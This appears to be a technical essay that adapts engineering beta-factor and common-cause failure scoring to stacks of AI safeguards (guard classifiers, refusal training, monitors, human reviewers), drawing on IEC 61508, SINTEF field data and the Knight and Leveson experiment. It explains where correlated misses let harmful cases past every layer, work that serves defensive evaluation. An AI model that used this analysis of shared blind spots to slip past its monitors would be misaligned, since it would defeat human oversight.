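# Adapting beta-factor dependence scoring to layered AI safeguards

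## What a beta factor measures and what counts as an AI safeguard layer

Developers of AI systems usually place several safeguards around one model, so that if a harmful request gets past one, another may still stop it. Reliability engineers have long used spare pumps and duplicate sensors for the same reason. They measure the limits of this redundancy with the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and so also disable the redundant components. They often estimate it with a scored checklist.

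A safeguard layer is one protection that can stop a harmful request, output or action. All the layers that apply to one AI system make up its stack. A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and the stack fails when every layer misses the same case.

The case for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply if their misses are unrelated. Two such layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases together miss 1%, and a third like them brings this down to 0.1%. But if two layers miss exactly the same cases, the pair still misses 10%, and the second layer adds no protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that writers on language-model security recommend stacking on the assumption that different defences make different mistakes, but had not measured whether this holds for any pair of safeguards.

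### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more protections fail. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that read a process through a single tap. Each sensor can fail by itself, but if solids plug the tap, both fail together. The solids are the root cause. The shared tap is the coupling factor, meaning whatever lets one cause reach several protections. The slides also list shared software, maintenance staff, procedures and location as coupling factors.

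Engineers have never settled on one definition of common-cause failure. The definition in IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, covers only concurrent failures that bring the whole system down. The nuclear industry's definition covers any case where two components fail close together as a direct result of a shared cause, which makes it more useful for AI stacks. If two of four layers miss a case for the same reason and a third catches it, no harm results, but the event is still evidence about dependence. A definition that excludes such events discards most of the data.

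Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate into independent and common-cause parts, and beta is the common-cause share of the total. A beta of 0.05 means that one failure in twenty also disables the redundant partners. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, and typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance.

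Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, carry the model over to AI systems that check other AI systems. Harmful cases arrive one at a time, so the calculation uses a probability per case instead of a failure rate per hour. Take two layers that each miss a share p of harmful cases:

- shared part: g = beta × p
- remaining rate: q = (p − g) / (1 − g)
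- joint miss = g + (1 − g)q²

Suppose two safeguard layers each check the same 1,000 harmful requests and miss 100 of them, and beta is 0.30. Then 30 of each layer's misses come from a shared cause, and both layers miss those same 30 requests. Each layer also misses 70 of the remaining 970 requests, or 7.2%. These misses are unrelated, so they coincide on only about five requests. Both layers therefore miss about 35 requests in all, compared with the 10 predicted by multiplying their miss rates.

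| Beta | Shared part g | Remaining rate q | Joint miss at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.30 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.46 | 4.6% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 9.0% |

The value 0.05 is the highest in the IEC 61508 checklist for logic solvers, and 0.30 is the highest in an older checklist by Humphreys. Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred 0.46 from a panel of language-model judges and assumed 0.90 for a reviewer from the same model family as the system under review. None of the four values was measured on a safeguard stack.

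Unless beta is quite small, the shared part makes up nearly all of the joint miss rate, and adding layers helps little. At a beta of 0.46, a third layer with the same weakness lowers the joint miss rate from 4.9% to 4.6%, and a hundredth layer leaves it at 4.6%. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states that no amount of redundancy in spacecraft hardware pushes the probability of total failure below the common-cause probability. He puts common causes at about a tenth of all failures.

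The top row of the table deserves some suspicion because the model only assumes that two layers with nothing in common have a beta of zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that reviewers who share no component still miss the same hard inputs. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, uses two emergency cooling pumps to explain why. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. If each pump fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is between p² and p, even though neither pump affects the other. For AI layers, the counterpart of bad conditions is case difficulty, which is how likely a case is to get past any layer, whatever the layers share.

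Beta can mislead as a score because it is a ratio and the usual calculation holds the total miss rate, p, fixed. When engineers remove a shared cause and beta drops, the calculated independent part, q, rises. In the table, q rises from 5.7% to 9.5% as beta falls from 0.46 to 0.05. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, calls this behaviour strange and says that practitioners often forget to correct for it. In reality, removing a cause of failure should lower p too.

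Littlewood worried that beta may not stay constant as components improve. If developers retrain two classifiers until each misses 5% of cases instead of 10%, but the retraining removes only mistakes peculiar to one classifier or the other, both will still miss 4.6% of cases for shared reasons. Beta then doubles from 0.46 to 0.92, and the joint miss rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.6%. Littlewood did not claim that this happens in practice. He said there was little hard evidence either way, for hardware or for software.

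### The four kinds of layer

A guard classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, that developers train to sort text into allowed and forbidden under a written policy. It checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it, the answer before the user does, or both. Alotaibi and Ahmed test a guard with 8 billion parameters that checks both. They also test safeguards that need less compute, including filters that flag text with improbable wording and probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations instead of text.

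Refusal training has no separate component. Developers train the model on examples until it declines harmful requests, so this layer reads whatever the model reads and acts while the model is writing. According to research that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, much of the effect is on the first few words of the answer. The lack of a separate component makes refusal training awkward to score. A classifier returns a verdict that developers can log, but a miss by refusal training only shows up as a harmful answer, and a person or another model has to judge whether the answer was harmful.

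A monitor reads an AI system's outputs, its calls to outside tools, and sometimes its written reasoning during a task. It is often a language model itself. Researchers distinguish a trusted monitor, typically a weaker model, from an untrusted one, which may be a copy of the model it watches. A monitor counts as a layer for a particular action only if it reads that action before it takes effect, while it can still be stopped. Reviewing the logs the next morning may be valuable for other reasons, but it doesn't make the monitor a layer for the actions recorded there.

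The last kind of layer is the human reviewer, who approves or rejects what other people or layers forward. The guard in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) is typical. It sorts an agent's proposed actions into safe, needing approval, and blocked, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model that gives the ambiguous ones a risk score from 0 to 100. The reviewer sees only the actions that need approval.

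In that arrangement, no person sees a harmful action that the guard marks as safe, so when the guard misses an action, the reviewer's chance of missing it is 100%, no matter how good the reviewer is. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes, but does not evaluate, a design in which three AI agents vote and a human steps in when they disagree. That design has a similar problem, because the human doesn't step in when all three agents make the same mistake.

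I would be wrong to call this a common-cause failure, though.

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reserves that term for dependencies that a plant's logic model does not already represent explicitly. Similarly, a reviewer's dependence on the guard's referrals belongs in the diagram of the stack, and beta measures the dependence that remains once the diagram is correct. When a reviewer reads the same cases as the AI layers, Ghanem and Al-Bander expect the remaining overlap to come from case difficulty, since a person shares no model, training data or tools with the system.

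### Unequal layers, phi and the conditional miss rate

Fleming's model was built for identical components, but a guard classifier and a monitor differ, especially in their miss rates. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the usual workaround, which is to take the geometric mean of the different failure rates and apply the model as usual. They warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude.

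Applying a beta factor to the geometric mean of two layers' miss rates can give an impossible result. If a guard misses 2% of harmful cases and a monitor misses 40%, the geometric mean is 8.9%, and a beta of 0.30 gives a shared part of 2.7%. But the two layers cannot both miss 2.7% of cases when the guard misses only 2%.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* avoids this by applying the shared fraction to the strongest component. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise gives each of two barriers its own remaining failure rate alongside a common term, though it presents the formula only as an illustration. Combining the two ideas, the shared part is 30% of the guard's 2% miss rate, or 0.6%, and the joint miss rate is 1.15%, compared with 0.8% for unrelated layers. But that 0.6% is 30% of the guard's misses and only 1.5%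 of the monitor's, so the same pair of layers has two betas.

The beta-factor model is also harder to apply to stacks of three or more layers, because it assumes that a failure affects either one component or all of them. A flaw that the guard and the monitor inherit from the same underlying model may not affect the human reviewer. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) handles this for nuclear control software by giving each set of components that shares a coupling factor its own beta, but the method still requires all components in a group to have the same failure probability.

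Phi needs no such assumption. It is the correlation between two layers' misses on the same cases, and it is 0 when the misses are unrelated. As *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets out, the chance that two components fail together is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance term. Phi is that covariance on a standard scale, which gives an exact identity for layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

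joint miss = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When phi is 0, this reduces to the multiplication argument. When two layers have equal miss rates, phi is close to beta; the 0.46 row of the table corresponds to a phi of about 0.43. When the rates are unequal, phi cannot reach 1. For the guard and monitor above, the highest possible phi is about 0.17, and at that value the monitor misses every case the guard misses. A phi of 0.17 may look weak, but it is the strongest possible correlation for this pair. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing phi across pairs with different miss rates without adjusting for this limit.

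They also caution that the identity describes two layers judging the same input in parallel, while a deployed stack runs its layers in sequence, so one layer may change what the next one receives.

The conditional miss rate is the probability that a second layer misses a case, given that the first has missed it. It equals the joint miss rate divided by the first layer's miss rate, so it depends on which layer comes first. In the example, the monitor misses 58% of the cases that the guard has missed, up from its usual 40%. With the order reversed, the guard misses 2.9% of the cases that the monitor has missed, up from its usual 2%. Both figures describe the same overlap, and either is of little use in a report that doesn't state its direction.

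For a developer who already has the guard and is deciding whether to pay for the monitor, 58% is the relevant figure, because the monitor would stop the other 42% of what the guard lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that even a strongly correlated second layer helps if it blocks any case that the first lets through.

The conditional miss rate differs from beta because it also counts joint misses that happen by coincidence, with no shared cause. In the table, a beta of 0.30 corresponds to a conditional miss rate of 35%. A log of joint misses does not show which ones were coincidences, so someone has to investigate each case or rely on a model to separate them.

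These quantities are easy to compute once someone has run every layer on the same cases and counted the misses. Engineers have often lacked these counts, so they turned to checklists that estimate beta from questions about design, staff and procedures. In 1996, Littlewood called the means of estimating dependence from design information very poor, and direct evidence of common failures extremely sparse. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can list what their layers share long before they have a useful number of joint misses to study. Can a checklist turn that list into a trustworthy beta, phi or conditional miss rate without those counts?

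## Expert judgement and field records behind the engineering checklists

Engineers have estimated beta from checklists since the 1980s. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found 20 models that descend from Fleming's beta factor. Nine estimate beta from past failures, nine from experts' judgements of the defences in place, and two from both. Judging defences requires no failure history, but the estimate then depends heavily on who grades the defences and who set the weight of each grade.

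### Humphreys' table

In the method Humphreys published in 1987, an analyst grades the defences of a group of redundant components against common causes on eight sub-factors, from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade is worth a number of points, with more points for weaker defences. The analyst adds up the eight numbers and divides by 51,000 to get beta.

| Sub-factor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
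| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Separation | 2,400 | 577 | 139 | 33 | 8 |
| Understanding | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Analysis | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Man-machine interface | 3,000 | 721 | 173 | 42 | 10 |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 360 | 87 | 21 | 5 |
| Control | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Tests | 1,200 | 288 | 69 | 17 | 4 |
| Total | 15,300 | 3,678 | 884 | 213 | 51 |
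| Beta (total ÷ 51,000) | 0.300 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The points come from Shorthill and colleagues, who recalculated Humphreys' table and got 0.300 for a system graded A throughout, compared with 0.302 in the original. The other totals are column sums. Redundancy also has two half-grades, A+ at 882 points and B+ at 212. The last two sub-factors, control and tests, concern the environment the equipment works in. Shorthill and colleagues warn that the names alone are not enough to grade a system and refer readers to the original guidance.

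Each step from one grade to the next divides beta by about 4.16. That is the fourth root of 300, the ratio between the highest and lowest beta in the table. So the points for B, C and D look like evenly spaced steps between two chosen ends, rather than values derived from records of systems graded B, C or D.

The steep spacing makes the worst grades dominate the total. A system with C grades throughout has a beta of 0.017. If its man-machine interface drops to an A, the total rises from 884 to 3,711 points and beta becomes 0.073, slightly worse than a system with B grades throughout. Excellent grades elsewhere don't help much, since a system with seven E grades and an A for man-machine interface still has a beta of 0.060.

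An engineer who wants a lower beta should improve the worst grade first. Moving the man-machine interface from A to B removes 2,279 points, compared with 32 for moving it from D to E.

The table can also produce an impossible result when a component belongs to several groups, because Shorthill and colleagues add the groups' betas together. A component in four groups with A grades throughout would have a total beta of 1.2, meaning that common causes account for 120% of its failures. They cite three corrections from Kančev and Čepin, who devised the method. An analyst can rescale the betas so that they sum to one, divide them all by the largest, or give each group a weight. Shorthill and colleagues advise choosing the correction that best matches the model's assumptions, which again relies on the analyst's judgement.

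### Adding points or multiplying them

In the partial beta factor method, also from 1987, the analyst gives each of 19 defences, such as functional diversity and maintenance, a partial beta between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means a strong defence. Beta is the product of the 19 partial betas.

Shorthill and colleagues show how multiplying the scores can go wrong. Suppose 18 of the defences are almost worthless, at 0.99 each, and the remaining one is good, at 0.1. Such a system should be badly exposed to common causes, but its beta is only 0.083. If the last defence were as weak as the others, beta would be 0.83, so one good score cuts it by a factor of ten. No single grade has that much effect in Humphreys' table. For a system with A grades throughout, the largest single improvement is raising the man-machine interface to an E, which only lowers beta from 0.300 to 0.241.

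The product also shrinks as the list grows. Adding a twentieth defence to the list and scoring it 0.9 lowers beta by a tenth, though the system hasn't changed. Small differences in an analyst's scoring habits also compound. Nineteen scores of 0.8 give a beta of 1.4%, but lowering each score to 0.7 reduces it to 0.1%.

This reflects a disagreement about how common causes work. Multiplying makes sense if every defence blocks a share of every cause, whereas adding makes sense if each weakness creates its own route to a joint failure, so that closing one route leaves the others open. The second view seems more accurate for hardware. Putting two sensors in separate rooms protects them from the same fire, but not from a technician who miscalibrates both.

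Adding the sub-factor scores has a weakness, because one sub-factor can't change the effect of another. Well-trained operators presumably make fewer mistakes with awkward controls, but in Humphreys' table an A for man-machine interface adds 3,000 points regardless of the safety culture.

### The 37 questions in IEC 61508

The IEC 61508 checklist is based on Humphreys' method but reverses the direction of the score. Engineers earn points for defences, so a high total means a low beta. The checklist has 37 questions in eight categories and appears in Annex D of part 6. In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), that annex is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and imposes no requirement. The descriptions below follow Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology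 for the β-Factor Estimation*.

| Scoring category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Separation | Physical distance between redundant units, such as two cameras in separate boxes |
| Diversity and redundancy | Different technologies or different teams for each redundant unit |
| Complexity, design, application, maturity and experience | Designs with a long record of success, few inputs and outputs, protection from excess voltage and current |
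| Assessment, analysis and feedback of data | Study of past failures, and reviews where designers look for shared causes to remove |
| Procedures and human interface | Detailed written instructions for installation and maintenance, and little need for people to intervene |
| Competence, training and safety culture | Training of designers, operators and maintainers, including on common causes |
| Environmental control | Keeping temperature, corrosion and vibration within the specified range |
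| Environmental testing | Tests that expose the system to heat, dust, corrosion and similar stresses |

The questions have two columns of points, X and Y, because programmable equipment can run diagnostic tests on itself while it works, and one channel can check another. In a draft of the annex, IEC (1997) explains the benefit with a cooling fan that serves several control channels. If the fan fails, all the channels will eventually overheat. But they warm at different rates and tolerate different temperatures, so the second channel may fail several tens of minutes after the first. Frequent tests will find the first failure and shut the plant down safely before the second one happens, so the redundancy still protects the plant even though the common cause remains.

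Diagnostic tests make some measures more effective, mostly those that keep channels different or apart, because these tend to spread failures out in time. Points for these measures go in column X, and points for measures that the tests don't affect go in column Y.

1. The analyst scores the sensors, the logic system and the actuators separately, because they work in different conditions. The logic may sit in an air-conditioned room while the sensors hang on pipework outdoors.
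2. The analyst answers the questions and adds up the points in each column.
3. The plain total, S = X + Y, goes into a table that converts it to beta. This beta applies to failures that the diagnostic tests cannot detect.
4. A second total, S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y, goes into the same table and gives a lower figure, beta_D, for failures that the tests do detect. Z is the credit for testing.
5. The rate of common-cause failures is beta times the rate of undetected dangerous failures, plus beta_D times the rate of detected ones.

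Suppose a pair of channels scores 40 points in column X and 30 in column Y, so S is 70. With a Z of 1, the X points count double and S_D is 110. With a Z of 0, S_D is also 70, and the system gets no credit for its tests.

IEC (2000) uses betas of 2%, 10% and 20% in its worked tables, and takes beta_D to be half of beta. If beta is 10% and the tests catch 90% of dangerous failures, the common-cause share is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 5.5%. In this example, good diagnostics nearly halve the effective beta without changing anything the channels share.

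BETAPLUS, a related checklist that also has two columns, is an example of this kind of scoring. O'Reilly's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* gives up to 85 points in one column and 55 in the other for putting programmable channels on separate circuit boards, and up to 95 and 65 for putting them in separate rooms or buildings. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100 and 25. The analyst may award any percentage of each maximum. The scores alone don't explain why the maximum for a separate building is only ten points higher in each column than the maximum for a separate circuit board.

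The IEC method covers hardware only, and the 2010 edition keeps this limit in the annex's title. IEC (1997) explained that beta is a fraction of the random hardware failure rate, which does not reflect how complex the software is, and that companies reporting common-cause failures mostly report those in hardware. IEC also thought it impracticable to model systematic failures, which come from design or programming mistakes rather than wear, and relied on the development practices in part 3 of the standard to make software faults rare enough. It told readers not to assume that the method gives a total failure rate that includes software. Shorthill and colleagues adapt Humphreys' table to software.

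### Where the weights and limits came from

According to Shorthill and colleagues, reliability engineers weighted Humphreys' sub-factors by how important they thought each one was. Humphreys then set the top and bottom of the scale to match values of dependent failure in the literature. Only those two ends of the scale are based on evidence, so the claim that the man-machine interface deserves two and a half times the weight of tests is expert opinion.

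IEC's 1997 draft states that no data on hardware common-cause failures were available to calibrate the method, and that its tables therefore rest on engineering judgement. It also concedes that there is only a "tenuous" justification for tying common-cause failures to random hardware failures, as every beta calculation does. IEC kept the link because people had found such a correlation in practice, and it suggested an indirect explanation. Frequent breakdowns lead to more repairs, and each repair is another chance for someone to make a mistake that affects several channels. Equipment that breaks down frequently also tends to be complex, so its designers and testers understand it less well.

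The corrections for larger groups have even weaker support. The 1997 draft kept the beta-factor model's all-or-nothing assumption, although it said that losing three channels is probably slightly less likely than losing two. The 2010 edition multiplies beta by a factor that depends on how many channels there are and how many must work. For three sensors of which two must work, that factor is 1.5, while IGEM, the British institution for gas engineers, uses 2. IGEM calls such values "a matter of conjecture and never likely to be demonstrated" and sees no justification for more than one significant figure.

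Uncertain inputs matter because beta often has a large effect on the final answer. *SIL Calculations* (2024), from the 61508 Association, a group of companies that use, make or certify safety equipment, works through a process-industry example with three pressure transmitters, a logic system and two shut-off valves. It uses a beta of 10% for the transmitters and valves and 2% for the logic system. The calculated result is 1.29 failures per thousand demands, of which the valves account for 1.05. Putting the valve numbers through the formula shows that about 90% of the valve figure comes from the common-cause term, which depends only on beta, how often a single valve fails and how often it is tested.

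The Association also reports that engineers typically use the most conservative beta without doing a proper evaluation, which means they skip the checklist. This affects what can be learned from the checklist's long service, because a good part of that service may consist of engineers entering 10% without using the checklist.

### What SINTEF found in the field

The best test of these numbers in the oil and gas industry comes from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They used written failure descriptions and conversations with operating staff to separate common-cause failures from independent ones. They counted a common-cause failure when components in the same group failed from the same root cause within a specified time.

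The failures that matter here are the dangerous ones that the equipment doesn't detect by itself. Staff usually discover them during a functional test or when the equipment is needed and doesn't work.

| Equipment | Components | Undetected dangerous failures | Of these, in a common-cause event | New suggested beta | 2013 handbook beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 (24%) | 12% | 5% |
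| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 17 (23%) | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 (52%) | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 (22%) | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 (27%) | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 (29%) | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 (29%) | 15% | 6% |

The suggested betas are two to four times the values in the 2013 handbook for PDS, the Norwegian petroleum industry's method for reliability calculations. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic.

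The handbook values did not come from the IEC checklist, so they do not test Annex D directly, but they are high in both available comparisons with checklists. All seven suggested betas are above the 10% that the 61508 Association uses for transmitters and valves. In Humphreys' table, a beta between 11% and 20% corresponds to grades between A and B, and a system graded B throughout gets only 7.2%. Either the equipment on these six installations had rather poor defences, or the checklists give betas that are too low for this kind of equipment.

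This difference changes the estimated failure rate. If the valves in the Association's example had the handbook's beta of 5%, the system would fail on about 0.82 demands per thousand. With SINTEF's 12%, and the same valves and tests, it would fail on about 1.47.

The raw shares, shown in brackets in the table, are about twice the suggested betas, and the gap is wider for fire dampers. Hauge and colleagues review several ways of estimating beta from such counts before they arrive at their values, rather than simply dividing one count by the other. One reason to expect a gap is that a common-cause event in a large population may hit only a few components. If corrosion spoils three of an installation's 200 valves, those three count as common-cause failures, but they may not include both valves of any redundant pair. Analysts have to judge how far to discount for this, so even a beta from field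 records depends partly on judgement.

The averages also hide large differences between sites. Some installations had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment, while others had an excessive share. A single beta for shutdown valves will therefore be wrong at most sites that use it.

Hauge and colleagues reintroduce the checklist to adjust the average beta from field records for a particular site. For each type of equipment, they list possible causes and defences in three categories: design, environment, and operation with maintenance and modifications. A user judges how relevant each cause is at the site and how well the defences work, and a weighting procedure then raises or lowers the average beta. The user therefore needs the checklist only to judge whether the site is better or worse than usual. This is far easier than also estimating the level of beta, as the Humphreys and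 IEC checklists required.

### Criticism and additions from Mälardalen

Govardhan Rao and colleagues, at Mälardalen University in Sweden and the train manufacturer Alstom, have examined the IEC method most closely in recent years. Their main complaint is that the standard doesn't explain how it assigns points to each question, so nobody can add a question and know how many points it should carry or how it would affect the conversion table. They also consider the questions out of date and say they leave out human factors and programmable controllers, although one of the eight categories does cover competence and training.

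Their proposal adds 33 questions, for 70 in all. They gathered 74 defence measures from the literature and merged them into ten groups, with separate groups for training, experience and diagnostic testing. Some of the questions cover people an engineer might not think to ask about, for example whether those who write the safety requirements or the application software have had training on common-cause failures. Others cover institutions, including whether the industry has strict government oversight.

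For scoring they borrow a formula from an earlier method:

beta = (score ÷ maximum possible score) × ceiling

The ceiling on beta is 10% if the organisation's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. An organisation with half the maximum score therefore gets a beta of 5%, 10% or 15%. The formula can accommodate new questions, since each one raises the maximum score, but it adds no new evidence about how often things fail together. The ceilings come from judgement and experience, as Humphreys' weights did, and the analyst's rating of safety culture alone can now triple the result.

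The argument for the longer list is that engineers get more protection the more defences they address. This is reasonable advice for engineers but a weaker claim about estimation, because a list of 70 questions with arbitrary weights may not estimate beta more accurately than a list of 37.

*Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) compared the IEC categories with historical safety data and found that operational factors contributed most to common-cause failures, while the standard emphasises design. The earlier review of 20 models pointed to a similar imbalance. The models that rely on graded defences use 39 factors, most of which relate to system design. One likely reason is that engineers apply a standard while designing a system, before they can assess how it will be operated and maintained. At that stage they may not be able to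 judge, for example, whether a maintenance crew will make the same mistake on both channels.

Govardhan Rao also says that the IEC method often gives conservative estimates, with betas that are too high, which leads to unnecessary safety features and extra cost. This seems to conflict with SINTEF's finding that joint failures are more common than reliability calculations assume. Both could be true, because railway signalling and offshore valves are different equipment in different surroundings, and SINTEF's comparison was with a handbook. Some of the complaints about conservative results may also come from users who take the highest value without filling in the checklist. Settling the question would require scoring a set of sites with the IEC questions, then counting later joint failures at those sites to see whether the ones with better scores had fewer.

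### What SINTEF needed to get its numbers

SINTEF could estimate betas because it had records for a lot of equipment. The seven groups contained 14,068 components, which had 795 undetected dangerous failures over the period of the records, 211 of them in common-cause events. Smoke detector failures on different installations are similar enough that it makes sense to count them together. Without that similarity, there would have been six small sets of records, some with no common-cause events for a given type of equipment.

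The equipment had also been in service long enough to fail, and staff had tested it regularly and recorded what they found. Reliability handbooks had long supplied ordinary failure rates, and the petroleum industry already ran large data collection projects. But Hauge and colleagues point out that the two main ones, OREDA and the Norwegian regulator's survey of risk trends, contain nothing specific on common-cause failures. The betas in use came from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. To estimate beta from a failure log, someone has to find out why each failure happened and whether another component failed for the same reason. At SINTEF this meant reading thousands of notifications and talking to the people who had written them.

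Even then the numbers are small. The 17 blowdown valve failures probably come from eight events or fewer, since each event has to involve at least two components. A count of eight is compatible with a true average between about three and sixteen. So SINTEF's 12% for these valves could easily be off by a factor of two, even though the study covered six installations and had the operators' cooperation.

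Good diagnostic tests make common-cause failures harder to count. If the tests detect the first channel's failure before the cooling fan's failure affects the second, the maintenance log shows one failed channel and no common-cause event. IEC (1997) expected such cases to go unrecognised. It also thought that betas from historical data were likely to be invalid for programmable systems, because the older equipment behind those data could not test itself as often. Programmable systems had no field records of their own yet, so IEC relied on judgement.

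## Software failures: theory, experiment and an adapted scoring table

IEC left software out of its checklist, but software is the closest engineering precedent for AI safeguards. A valve fails because it has worn or corroded, and the valve beside it may have worn less, but software doesn't wear out. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that a program fails when an input reaches a mistake that has been in the code since someone wrote or changed it. It will then fail on that input every time until someone fixes the mistake. A guard classifier that misses a harmful request hasn't broken down either, and it would probably miss the same request again.

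Engineers still describe software failures with probabilities, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. Unlike a spare hardware part, a second copy of a program offers no protection if it receives the same input in the same state, because it contains the same mistakes.

In practice, two running copies of a program are rarely in exactly the same state. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely linked machines. The second copy survived 82% of software failures, which corresponds to a beta of roughly 0.18. They also cite an experiment in which researchers reran failed programs on slightly altered inputs. Depending on the bug, the chance of a repeat failure ranged from 0 to 99%.

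The other way to get a useful spare is to write a different program. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. The aim is for separate teams to make different mistakes. The drawback was that three programs cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

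### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson took the specification from an earlier experiment and rewrote it to remove the ambiguities that experiment had exposed.

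The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions by email. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The cases were different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

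Six programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, but they did so on 1,255. The expected numbers in the table below are calculated from the individual programs' failure rates.

| Programs failing on the same case | Cases observed | Cases expected if failures were unrelated |
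|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | Less than 0.01 |

Knight and Leveson measured the gap at 100.5 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

When one program failed on a case, a second program picked at random failed on it 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times the average failure rate, so the failures are clearly related. But 1.8% is still a low conditional miss rate, similar to the betas of 1% to 10% that engineers assign to well-designed redundant hardware.

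Pairs of programs also differed greatly from one another, which the average doesn't show. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been unrelated, the two programs would have been expected to fail together on less than one case. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 cases, but no Virginia program failed on any of those.

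A checklist of questions about design, staff and procedures would have had the same answers for programs 8 and 20 as for programs 8 and 24. In both pairs, the programmers worked on opposite sides of the country from the same specification, in the same programming language, and their programs passed the same kind of test. Yet program 20 failed on 100% of the cases that program 8 failed on, and program 24 failed on none of them.

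Knight and Leveson found 45 mistakes, and about half involved more than one program. Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

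### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had imposed no proper development process and had tested the programs too lightly. They also thought the six-page specification described a problem too small to allow much diversity. At UCLA, they had six teams write a flight-control program in six languages and found 93 mistakes, of which only two pairs were identical.

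Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical mistakes rather than coincident failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs often made both fail on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification fixed the algorithms, variables and data structures, and Knight and Leveson thought this left the six programs with practically the same design.

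The critics also blamed the use of student programmers, but all the university experiments used students. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program still failed together with the program of a Virginia student who had none.

The best evidence supporting Knight and Leveson came from NASA. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Their development method was close to UCLA's, and Kelly was on the team.

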